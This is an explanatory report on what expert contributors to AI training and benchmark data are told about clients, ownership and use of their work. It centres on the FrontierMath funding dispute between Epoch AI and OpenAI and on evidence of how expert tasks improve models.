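# What expert contributors to AI training and evaluation data are entitled to know

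## Who makes AI data, and what might they want to know?

AI companies pay people to write, label, rate and test some of the data they use to train and evaluate their models. These contributors include mathematicians, doctors and screenwriters, as well as people who tag photographs for a few dollars a day. Most work through a vendor, a firm that recruits contributors and sells what they produce. The buyer, or client, is usually the AI company whose model the work will train or test. Contributors often don't learn who the client is, what the work is for or who may buy it later. Whether anyone owes them this information depends partly on what they make and how many firms stand between them and the client.

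### Four kinds of contributor

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. A mathematician who writes for such a benchmark supplies a problem, an answer that a grader or a computer can check, and usually a full solution. The work is like setting an exam, and a problem likewise loses most of its value once the models being tested have been exposed to the answer.

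An annotator labels existing material, for example by marking the pedestrians in a street video. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026) describes Ernest, a former online tutor who listened to minute-long clips of dialogue at a tenth of normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped speaking. He assumed the clips would help a chatbot converse naturally, but he did not know what they were for.

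Experts who rate model answers contribute their judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person compares several answers to one prompt and picks the best. Engineers train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the second model. This work continues on a large scale. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found hundreds of contractors rating ChatGPT's replies to real users, partly to make the chatbot flatter people less.

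According to Dzieza, simple grading produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful, except in software, where a computer can run the code to check whether it works. AI companies therefore began paying professionals to write something like a test for other fields. This is usually a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer must contain. Experts also write the ideal answer (a "golden output"), sometimes with the reasoning that leads to it, and invent "stumpers", requests that make the current model fail. For the largest orders, teams of consultants or lawyers spend days producing the emails, slides and forecasts of an imaginary company, so that another team can set tasks inside it.

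A red-teamer looks for harmful or faulty behaviour in a model and hands over the prompts that brought it out. Silva reports in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research centre SOMO, that data workers' tasks include checking that chatbots give no instructions for violence or self-harm. In *Mercor*, a research report for investors, Kim lists red-teaming among the services that AI companies need experts for. A developer can use the results to train the model to refuse such prompts, or to decide whether to release it. Red-teaming overlaps with other expert work, since an accountant who writes questions to stump a model is also looking for failures, though the goal there is a more capable model.

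### From the client to the contributor

One job that Dzieza followed shows where information stops being passed on. An AI developer ordered sample prompts, ideal answers and rubrics from Mercor, a San Francisco vendor founded in 2023. Both firms knew who was buying and what. Mercor then needed hundreds of writers. Katya (a pseudonym), an unemployed content marketer, found the job through a LinkedIn post by a different company, Crossing Hurdles, which promised copywriting work from $45 an hour. She saw Mercor's name only after clicking. An AI system interviewed her, and some weeks later Mercor sent a contract and asked her to install monitoring software. In the project's chat channel, the managers spoke only of "the client" and did not explain the project's purpose. They paused the project two days after she started, then cancelled it.

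So the vendor's staff who dealt with the client did not tell the people they hired the client's name or the purpose of the work. Code names help keep this information hidden, as do non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid a person to reveal specified information. Contributors who work out who the client is are not allowed to tell even their colleagues, and one Mercor agreement lets them describe their work only in phrases such as improving models "for a top AI lab". Some are so afraid of revealing something by accident that they disguise even the code names on public forums, for example by calling a project named Raven "Poe".

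Some platforms also don't disclose the vendor's name. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* recounts a 2023 investigation by The Verge, which found that Kenyans labelling data on Remotasks did not know that the platform belonged to Scale AI, one of the largest vendors. Neither company's website mentioned the other. Scale AI also owns Outlier, a platform for work on language models. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that in other chains, contracts pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. CWA, the American communications workers' union, also describes long chains of suppliers and platforms.

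Outsourced workers sometimes know who the client is. The Nairobi staff of the outsourcing firm Sama knew they worked on Meta's products because, as one of them told Arends, they used Meta's own software all night.

Clients have a commercial reason for secrecy, because the material they pay experts to write reveals a good deal about what they want their next models to do. Silva recounts that when Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, Google cut its ties with the vendor, reportedly to keep its plans and data from Meta. This concern justifies hiding a client's identity from rivals, but it is a weaker reason to hide it from contributors, who are already bound by an NDA. Still, a company with thousands of people on one project may reasonably doubt that all of them would keep quiet.

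Terms of reuse can also get lost after the work is finished. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks that AI developers can license immediately. Even a candid vendor could not give someone writing such a task a full list of buyers, because the sales come later, but it could say that it intends to resell the task.

### Training, scoring and holding back

A finished task is a file that might contain a tax question, an expert answer and a rubric of four criteria. How the client uses that file determines what the contributor has contributed to.

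If the client uses a task for training, engineers run the question through the model and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its output moves closer to the expert's answer or meets more of the criteria. They repeat this over many tasks.

If the client uses an expert's data only to evaluate a model, a grader scores the model's answers against the rubric. This does not change the model's parameters, but the score can influence what the developer does next.

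A holdout set is stricter. Whoever runs the benchmark withholds the answers, and sometimes the questions, from the developers being tested. Otherwise the problems may end up in training data, by design or by accident, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill.

The same kind of task can serve any of these uses, and its author cannot tell which by looking at it. Mercor's benchmark *APEX-Agents* consists of 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, each with a rubric and an ideal output. Its terms reserve the tasks for evaluation and forbid training on them. The benchmark is not a holdout set, because the ideal outputs are included in the download. Mercor also offers 2,620 tasks under the APEX-Agents name in its catalogue of training data, alongside sets named after other well-known benchmarks, such as BrowseComp and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam). A lawyer who is told that she is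 "writing for APEX-Agents" cannot tell from that whether her tasks will be used for evaluation or training.

### The size of the trade

Silva counted almost 500 companies in data collection and labelling, and found from public information that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. They may use more, because in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which annotation services they used. The main vendors for expert work include Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake. Older outsourcing firms include Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama, which announced in November 2026 that it was winding down.

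Head counts come mostly from the vendors, who have an interest in large numbers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), put the company's network at more than five million experts when it raised money at a $20 billion valuation in November. In March, Dzieza reported that, by Mercor's own count, about 30,000 people worked on its platform in a given week. The weekly figure is the better guide to the workforce. Single projects can still be very large. An internal document obtained by Cox (2026) and described in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* mentions more than ten thousand contractors on some OpenAI projects.

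Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from developers of AI models, and pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Contractors therefore receive about $2.3 million a day, which fits the figure of more than $2 million in Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*. In late 2025 they received $1.5 million a day. Divided among 30,000 people, the current amount is a little over $500 a week each.

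Pay varies enormously around that average. Late in 2025, Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, summarising Bloomberg, gave Mercor's hourly rates as $20 to $185 and Surge AI's as up to $1,000 for startup chiefs and venture capitalists. By October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). These are advertised rates, and the work comes in bursts. In a passage that Longreads reprints, Dzieza met a playwright who made $10,000 a month. Dzieza also met a graphic designer whose Mercor project for Meta closed and reopened under a new name, with the hourly rate cut from $21 to $16. The Sama worker who spoke to Arends earned about $230 a month before tax. In Brazil, small online tasks pay under $2 an hour on average, according to Dias's *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*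 (2026).

### Five things a contributor may want to know

1. Who pays. The funder, whoever supplies the money, need not be the client: a research institute can build a benchmark with an AI company's money. A contributor may object to a particular company, or may simply want to know how much the work is worth to the buyer before agreeing a price.

2. Who gets access and ownership. This covers resale as well as the first buyer. Mercor is looking for more clients in Asia, Chinese model developers among them, as The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported in November 2026. It also covers thieves. In March 2026 a hacking group claimed to have taken four terabytes of Mercor's data, and Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, notes that the haul allegedly included contractors' personal details and video interviews.

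3. What the work will be used for. The client's name does not settle this, since one company may train chatbots, sell advertising and supply governments. Dias found a project that paid Americans $25, and Indians $7, for photographs and videos of their identity documents. It did not say where the images would go.

4. Whether the work makes AI more capable. Some contributors fear that they are training their own replacements, and others worry about the pace of AI development generally. The effect of expert data can be large for its size: Mercor (2026) reported "dramatic improvements" in an openly available model after training on fewer than 1,000 expert tasks. Mercor sells such tasks, so it is hardly a neutral judge.

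5. What risks the task carries. Some annotators spend their days on images of murder and child abuse, according to an open letter by Nairobi workers that Privacy International cites. For a well-paid lawyer the risk may be a leaked Social Security number, or a breach of an NDA.

Public reporting by AI companies might not provide these answers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on 100 indicators of openness, covers the sources of human-made data and the workers' instructions, pay, location and protections. It has no indicator for what workers were told about the client or how the data would be used.

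### Four senses of "entitled"

A contributor is legally entitled to information if a statute, a regulation or a court can compel someone to provide it. A contributor's legal rights depend heavily on employment status, so two people doing identical work may have different rights if only one is an employee under the law. A 2025 lawsuit, for example, accused Surge AI of wrongly treating its annotators as independent contractors, and so denying them the minimum wage, overtime and breaks that Californian employees receive (Bloomberg Law, *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit*, 2025).

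An entitlement by contract or promise comes from what a particular vendor or client said it would do. It can exceed the legal minimum and need not be in writing. Workers on the Meta project that Dzieza describes had heard that it would run to the end of the year, but it closed in early November. A court might find that nobody had made a binding commitment, but someone who had budgeted for December would still have reason to complain.

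Professional norms are the standards that a field enforces on its members through journals, licensing bodies and reputation. Medical researchers, for example, expect to obtain informed consent, which means voluntary agreement from people who know the facts that matter to their decision. Academics expect papers to name their funders. A doctor or mathematician who takes work from a vendor may bring these expectations to the job, though the vendor never agreed to them.

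A moral entitlement does not depend on a rule or contract recognising it, so it needs an argument. The sociologist Milagros Miceli makes a moral claim of this kind when she tells Dias that "all workers should know who they are working for". Even if Katya's contract was lawful and Mercor kept to every word of it, Miceli's claim implies that someone should have told Katya the client's name.

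## What were the FrontierMath mathematicians not told?

Unlike Katya at Mercor, many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath did not know that their work was for a client. OpenAI had commissioned the problems from their employer, Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. OpenAI would own the problems and see most of the solutions. When this came out, Epoch answered its critics publicly and in some detail, so outsiders know more about this deal than about most others in the industry.

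### From the pilot to the apology

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot version of the benchmark. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise and ordered 300 problems. These facts come from Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, after the dispute began.

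More than 60 mathematicians took part. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), Epoch required each problem to be new and unpublished, with less than a 1 per cent chance that a model would guess the answer. Other mathematicians then reviewed the problem. Epoch's job advertisement offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality.

Epoch also wanted to keep the problems from leaking to AI developers. It had contributors sign NDAs and told them not to email their problems or write them up in Overleaf or Colab, which are online tools for mathematical documents and code. The NDAs covered only the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

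Epoch announced FrontierMath on 8 November 2024. The Fields medallists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers vouched for the difficulty of the research-level problems they had seen. None of the six models Epoch tested solved more than 2 per cent of the whole set. The paper did not mention OpenAI. Epoch had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose its involvement but did not yet have it.

On 20 December OpenAI presented its new model o3, which had scored 25.2 per cent on FrontierMath. Epoch, which had received permission shortly before, posted a fifth version of the paper the same day that added the line "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Readers could not tell from this whether OpenAI had given money, advice or computing time, or learn that it owned the problems.

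In mid-January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors complained on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the risks of AI, that Epoch had not actively told the mathematicians about OpenAI's funding, even after 20 December. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. By 21 January Fortune had covered the story in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025), which also questioned what o3's score was worth. A few days later Epoch published its clarification, which for the first time set out the terms on ownership and access.

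### Who owned the problems and who could see them

OpenAI owns all 300 problems. It was to receive the statements and solutions for 250 of them, but only the statements for the other 50, which form the holdout set. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it may not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. In practice, this gave OpenAI access that its competitors did not have.

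The holdout set was meant to let Epoch check OpenAI's scores independently. Besiroglu wrote in his apology as if the set already existed. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said on Reddit that Epoch was still developing it, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model*. Glazer believed o3's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. So when OpenAI announced the score, Epoch had no finished holdout set to confirm it with. Even the finished set offers limited protection, because a company that has the questions could pay other mathematicians to answer them.

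Epoch also had no written promise that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Besiroglu described a "verbal agreement". Several readers urged Epoch to get it in writing. One contributor replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring, since outsiders might be unable to check whether OpenAI had kept it. Another reader pointed out that breaking a written promise would at least carry a greater legal risk.

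OpenAI's account went further than the promise. bruce, an Effective Altruism Forum user who collected both sides' statements, quotes an OpenAI employee as saying the company had not used FrontierMath in any way to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1. The employee said OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had finalized the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the version it would announce.

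Later tests are consistent with OpenAI having kept its word about training. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the original problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of those whose solutions it lacked. On a harder set that Epoch added later, the model solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had seen and 55 per cent of those it had not. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the samples are small and could miss a modest advantage. The results also can't show what happened with o3, an earlier model.

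A promise not to train on the problems leaves other uses open. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a LessWrong post from the same weeks, argues that a developer could still improve its models by using such problems to check whether its methods were working. A contributor who wanted to avoid speeding up AI development would therefore have needed to know about OpenAI's access to the problems as well as its funding.

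### Did the contract prevent Epoch from telling them?

Epoch gave two accounts of its contract within about a week. Besiroglu wrote in his apology that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source" and about OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch wrote in its clarification that the contract "did not prevent us from disclosing to our contributors" that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission only to disclose the company's involvement publicly.

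Both statements can be true if the contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI but let it say that some AI company was paying. Besiroglu's apology supports this reading. He said Epoch had told some mathematicians about funding from an AI lab without naming the lab, which would have broken the contract if it had banned all disclosure.

The two accounts still differ on what Epoch did wrong. The apology alone suggests that Epoch's mistake was signing a restrictive contract that left it no choice. In the clarification, Epoch concedes that it could have told every contributor about the AI company from the start but hadn't done so systematically.

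Without the text of the contract, it remains unclear whether Epoch was also allowed to say that this unnamed company would own the problems and read the solutions. Besiroglu's apology suggests that it was not, and the clarification doesn't address the point.

The contract is an even weaker explanation for what happened after 20 December. By then Epoch was free to name OpenAI and had done so in its paper. bruce's summary repeats the allegation that Epoch still did not contact the mathematicians. Epoch acknowledges that it did not explain the ownership and access terms at that point.

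Some readers suspected that Epoch had kept quiet because it expected mathematicians to refuse. Others thought that different staff might have recruited the mathematicians and negotiated with OpenAI, so nobody took responsibility for telling them. The second explanation makes Epoch look better, but the mathematicians would have been equally uninformed under both.

### What the mathematicians had assumed

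According to the contractor's post, most contributors believed that their problems would stay private and that only Epoch would use them. Epoch's secrecy rules must have encouraged this belief, because a mathematician who is told not to email a problem in case it reaches an AI developer has little reason to suspect that an AI developer commissioned it.

Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, reported on X that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly to FrontierMath did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most said they were not sure they would have contributed if they had known. Six people are at most a tenth of the contributors, and those who felt wronged were probably the most willing to talk, so we can't tell from her report how common this reaction was.

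At least one contributor had guessed that OpenAI was involved. They wrote in a comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* that the project clearly had an industry sponsor, though this was only implied, and that OpenAI was the obvious guess. They thought FrontierMath did less for safety, relative to its effect on capabilities, than their other research, and drafted an email to withdraw. They never sent it, and later thought staying had been right.

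This comment partly helps Epoch, because it shows that an attentive contributor could guess who the sponsor was. But it also shows how much the information mattered. One person nearly left because of a guess, and colleagues who did not guess never had the chance to consider the sponsor in their own decisions.

The contractor who first complained also raised the issue of pay. Many people will accept less pay from a non-profit funded mainly by donations than from a company like OpenAI. A mathematician who wrote a problem for $500 as a contribution to public research might have asked for more if they had known that OpenAI would own the problem.

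Critics objected to different things. On a chat forum for users of Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, Rute (2025) asked whether people were upset about the secrecy, OpenAI's power, a suspicion of cheating or the way Epoch had advertised the benchmark's difficulty. Rute expected o3's results to more or less hold up and thought Epoch was sincerely trying to put things right. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that human-level AI is near, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" in an interview for Fortune. He was concerned with what OpenAI had led the public to believe, which is separate from what Epoch owed the mathematicians.

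Some readers objected only to the concealment. One wrote under the contractor's post that OpenAI's money and its access to the solutions were acceptable but hiding them was not, and that people would trust Epoch less in future. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* saw nothing wrong with a safety organisation taking an AI company's money, "As long as you don't claim otherwise."

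This is a reasonable view of Epoch's choice of funder, but it can't be the whole complaint. Concealing the sponsor wronged the mathematicians largely because some of them cared who it was. A mathematician who would have refused to work for OpenAI has given it work they can't take back, while one who is happy to work for OpenAI loses little by not being told, except perhaps in negotiating a fee.

### The defence of the deal

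Epoch defends OpenAI's ownership mainly by arguing that commissioned work normally belongs to the buyer. It also argues that evaluations of this quality need substantial resources, and that working with industry makes a benchmark more useful to the field. One LessWrong reader estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

Keeping a benchmark accurate also takes continuing work. Epoch originally estimated from a sample that about one problem in twenty contained an error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch released a new version of the whole benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12.

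There is also a practical case for giving an AI company access. Another commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* argued that Epoch might not be able to afford to test the best models at full strength. OpenAI had spent roughly $400,000 running o3 on another benchmark, ARC, an amount the commenter compared to the salaries of two or three Epoch researchers. If Epoch wants to know what the strongest models can do, it may have to let their developers run the test. The same commenter doubted that the deal had helped OpenAI much, since the company could have hired mathematicians itself with little delay.

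These are good arguments for making the deal, but they don't justify hiding it from the people who did the work. If selling commissioned problems to the buyer is normal, Epoch could have explained the arrangement in two sentences. OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to keep its name from competitors, but the mathematicians were already signing NDAs, and Epoch and OpenAI could have extended these to cover the client's name. Besiroglu conceded that the mathematicians "deserved to know who might have access to their work" and that Epoch should have refused any agreement that prevented it from telling them.

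### Has Epoch kept its promise?

In its clarification, Epoch promised to give all contributors access to information about industry funding and data access "before participating", and to disclose both publicly without being asked. Before January 2025 the mathematicians had mainly a moral claim to this information, but Epoch's contributors can now also cite its promise.

The first test was Tier 4, which OpenAI had also commissioned. Its problems are harder than the original ones, now called Tiers 1–3. In May 2025 Epoch invited mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend to finish Tier 4. On the event's website, Epoch told prospective participants that OpenAI was paying for FrontierMath and would have access to the problems for evaluation, apart from a held-out set. Epoch did not say there who would own the problems or whether OpenAI had promised, in writing or otherwise, to use them only for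 evaluation.

The rules for contributors remained strict. *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, in Scientific American, reports that participants signed an NDA requiring them to communicate only through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The organisers feared that an AI model might scan ordinary email and learn the problems. Authors received $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve, far more than the original rates. The difficulty of the problems may explain the increase, but these authors could also find out who was funding the payments.

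Epoch withholds more of Tier 4 from OpenAI than of the original set. OpenAI has neither the statements nor the solutions for 20 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives these figures alongside GPT-5 Pro's test results, so readers can see that OpenAI did not have five of the eight problems the model solved.

Unlike the original FrontierMath benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, so there are no solutions to hand over. Epoch AI instead sells access to verifiers, programs that check whether a proposed solution is correct. When it released 14 pilot problems with a grant from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Epoch promised to offer this access on equal terms and never exclusively. Anyone who contributed after that could know that AI companies might buy access, but not which ones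 would.

By the full launch in July 2026, there was one buyer, OpenAI. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* names OpenAI as the buyer and says Epoch alone owns the project. OpenAI was still the only buyer Epoch AI listed that autumn.

This table shows what OpenAI could see in each set. The figures for Tiers 1–4 cover the private problems and predate the June 2026 revision.

| Problem set | Source of money | What OpenAI has | What Epoch withholds from OpenAI |
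|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290 problems) | OpenAI | All statements, 237 solutions | 53 solutions |
| Tier 4 (48 problems) | OpenAI | 28 statements with solutions | 20 statements with solutions |
| Open Problems (50 problems at the July 2026 expansion) | Schmidt Sciences, sales of verifiers | Paid access to verifiers | No solutions known when Epoch adds a problem |

If a company buys the verifiers for Open Problems and its model finds a solution, it must tell both Epoch and the problem's contributor, and all three then share the right to publish the solution. Contributors therefore learn something about how a client has used their work after they hand it over, which is rare in this trade. Epoch did not announce such terms for the earlier sets. Contributors also remain free to work on their problems themselves.

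Epoch's public record is less complete for its other projects. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024 and a software engineering benchmark for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in 2025, but not who can see the resulting tasks. On the same page, Epoch repeats its commitment to disclose industry sponsorship and data access agreements, but says it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

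Epoch also doesn't publish what its commercial clients pay. It gives the amounts of most donations, such as $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner for a benchmark pilot, but lists OpenAI's commission for FrontierMath without a figure. A mathematician can now find out that OpenAI paid for the benchmark but not how much, and knowing the amount would help them judge whether $1,000 for a problem was a fair price.

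Epoch has largely kept the public part of its promise for FrontierMath. It is harder to judge from outside whether Epoch has told each contributor in time, because a notice on a website doesn't prove a mathematician saw it before starting work. The best evidence would be the invitations and contracts Epoch sends to contributors.

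## Can anyone tell contributors whether their work makes AI more capable?

Before a mathematician starts work, Epoch can tell her who will own her problem and who will see the solution, but not how much the problem will add to what AI can do. That depends on how the client uses the problem and what the client would have done without it. But engineers understand fairly well the ways a contribution can strengthen a model, and a client knows in advance which of them its contract allows.

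### How a task can strengthen a model

Experts' work makes a model more capable most directly when the model is trained on their answers. The Information's *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* reports that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer PhD-level questions, then used the answers to help its models handle similar questions from customers. Biologists, for example, compared laboratory methods that could test gene variants for under $50,000.

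A developer can also train a model with an expert's rubric and no expert answer. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes how Surge AI does this. The model attempts a task several times, and an AI judge checks each attempt against the rubric. For two of Surge's datasets, the reward is (c + 0.5a)/1.5, where c is the share of criteria met and a is 1 if the attempt meets all of them and 0 otherwise. With four criteria, an attempt that meets three earns 0.5 and one that meets all four earns 1. Training then makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the engineers discard them, which helps explain why clients want tasks that their current model sometimes fails.

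Tasks reserved for evaluation can improve a model too, because developers use scores to decide which version or training method to keep. Mercor did this with APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks whose terms forbid training on them. *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes how Mercor's engineers trained a small model with several different settings, ran each version three times on the tasks, and used the results to choose settings for a model about ten times larger. One change, to how the training procedure weighted long and short attempts, raised the score by 3.9 percentage points. None of the tasks entered the training data, but the people who wrote them still helped Mercor find a better training method, which it then published for anyone to use.

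Written solutions can help a developer build a better grader. With a mathematician's full solution, engineers can check whether an AI grader detects a false step in a model's proof, and revise the grader until it does. Similarly, Mercor's staff hand-labelled 1,407 rubric items from 337 attempts at APEX-Agents tasks to improve the instructions for its AI grader (Mercor, 2026). If a developer uses a better grader to assign rewards, the next model learns from more accurate feedback.

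A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble those in a benchmark. Mercor's larger model was trained on 1,928 expert tasks with the "same shape" as the benchmark but none of its prompts or imaginary companies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can generate synthetic examples from a small sample of data, or use the sample to decide how to weight its other training data.

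Finally, a task may leak into later training data unintentionally. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that its models had been exposed to those flaws, so it built a new version from flaws found in the previous three months. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100 per cent on the original and 39 per cent on the new version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5 to 5.5 per cent. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

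A promise not to train on a contribution rules out only some of these uses:

| What the developer does | Does a promise not to train on the contribution rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Trains a model on the expert's answer | Yes |
| Rewards a model for meeting the expert's rubric | Yes, if "training" includes reinforcement learning |
| Chooses between versions or training methods by their scores | No |
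| Checks an AI grader against the expert's solution | No, unless it trains the grader on the solution |
| Makes or buys similar tasks | No |
| Lets the task leak into later training data | Yes, but accidents can still happen |

Withholding the tasks from the developer blocks more of these routes than a promise does. A company that never receives the problems can't run them every night on its latest experiments. It can still learn something when the benchmark's owner tests a finished model and publishes the score, but this happens far less often.

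### How small an improvement can a benchmark detect?

Choosing models by their scores works better on a large benchmark because the scores vary less by chance. Suppose a model solves 25 per cent of the problems. The standard error, which measures how much that score would typically vary with a different sample of similar problems, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share solved and n is the number of problems. For 300 problems it is √(0.25 × 0.75/300) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 6 points for 50 problems.

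When two models take separate tests of the same size, both scores are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score, or about 3.5 points on 300 problems and 8.7 on 50. A difference is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level if it is at least about twice its standard error, which is roughly 7 points on the large set and 17 on the small one. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference, the true gap would need to be about 10 points on the large set and 24 on the small one.

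Giving both models the same problems makes the comparison more precise, because problems that both solve or both fail no longer add noise. Suppose one model solves 75 of 300 problems and another solves 90. If each model had a different set of problems, this 5-point gap would not be statistically significant. But if both had the same set, and only 25 problems were solved by just one model, 20 by the stronger and 5 by the weaker, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about once in 250 tries. On a 50-problem test with the same rate of disagreement, only about four problems would be solved by just one model. Even if the same model solved all four, chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in eight.

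Surge AI's results show the same effect. Mehta and Chen compared a model before and after training on the same coding tasks. On a benchmark of 635 tasks, it gained 5.2 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.3 to 7.1. On another, with 112 tasks, it gained 4.7 points, but the interval ran from −0.7 to 9.8, so the researchers could not rule out that training had made no difference. FrontierMath's Tier 4 has even fewer problems. GPT-5 Pro once set a record there by solving one more problem than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a lead that Epoch AI called not statistically significant.

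But developers don't have to wait for statistical significance. If they always keep the version with the higher score, they will be right more often than wrong, and they can rerun the test to reduce the noise. Mercor found that a model's score on its 480 tasks varied by 1 to 3 points between runs, so it averaged three runs. Unlimited access to a benchmark is therefore much more useful to a developer than a single score.

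One mathematician's problem changes the score on a 300-problem benchmark by at most a third of a percentage point, far less than the noise. A client might be able to estimate what the whole benchmark contributed to its research, but it could not isolate the effect of her problem.

### What happened when developers trained on people's work

Singh and colleagues tested the value of data from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They trained three copies of a small model from the AI company Cohere, with 0, 30 or 70 per cent of the training data from the Arena. They then compared each with a similar-sized Meta model on 500 difficult questions from Arena users, using GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of its comparisons, the 30 per cent copy won 42.7 per cent and the 70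 per cent copy won 49.9 per cent.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same three versions scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent. So the Arena data made the model much better at answering the kind of question Arena users ask, but didn't improve its general knowledge. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena and had complained that its models appeared there too rarely. But the experiment used Cohere's own model, and its conclusion doesn't depend on whether the Arena treated Cohere fairly.

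Expert tasks can have broader effects. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Applied Compute trained GLM-4.7, an openly available model, on almost 2,000 Mercor tasks. The model rose from 17th to 4th on the APEX-Agents leaderboard, but its scores on two difficult academic tests, HLE and GPQA, did not change significantly.

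*Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026) then reports how the same model did on three other benchmarks. On GDPval, where experts compare a model's work with a professional's, the model's share of wins and ties rose from 55.0 to 62.7 per cent, though in a single run. The model gained 8.0 points on Toolathalon, a test of using software tools, and 5.7 on APEX, Mercor's test of professional reasoning.

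The gain on APEX was largest in medicine and law, although the training tasks covered only law, consulting and corporate finance. Robinson found that the trained model was better at keeping important details in its medical answers. In one diagnostic task, the original model had left out some of the veins that needed scanning. A lawyer who wrote tasks for this project may have helped a model give better medical answers, and nobody could have told her that when she signed up.

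Mehta and Chen's results are less uniform. They trained Nemotron 3.5 Super, an NVIDIA model, separately on each of five Surge AI datasets. It gained between 4.5 and 13.8 points on the twelve main benchmarks, four of which Surge built. Training on questions about PDF documents also raised its score on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks, by 8.0 points, but it broke at least one rule in 40.0 per cent of those tasks, up from 34.7 per cent.

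Other skills didn't transfer. After training on chart questions, the model gained 11.2 points on Surge's chart benchmark when it could use code and enlarge parts of the image, but only 0.2 without those tools. The software dataset raised scores on one version of a well-known coding benchmark but left scores on another, SWE-bench Verified, essentially unchanged. Even a client with the finished dataset would have had trouble predicting these results.

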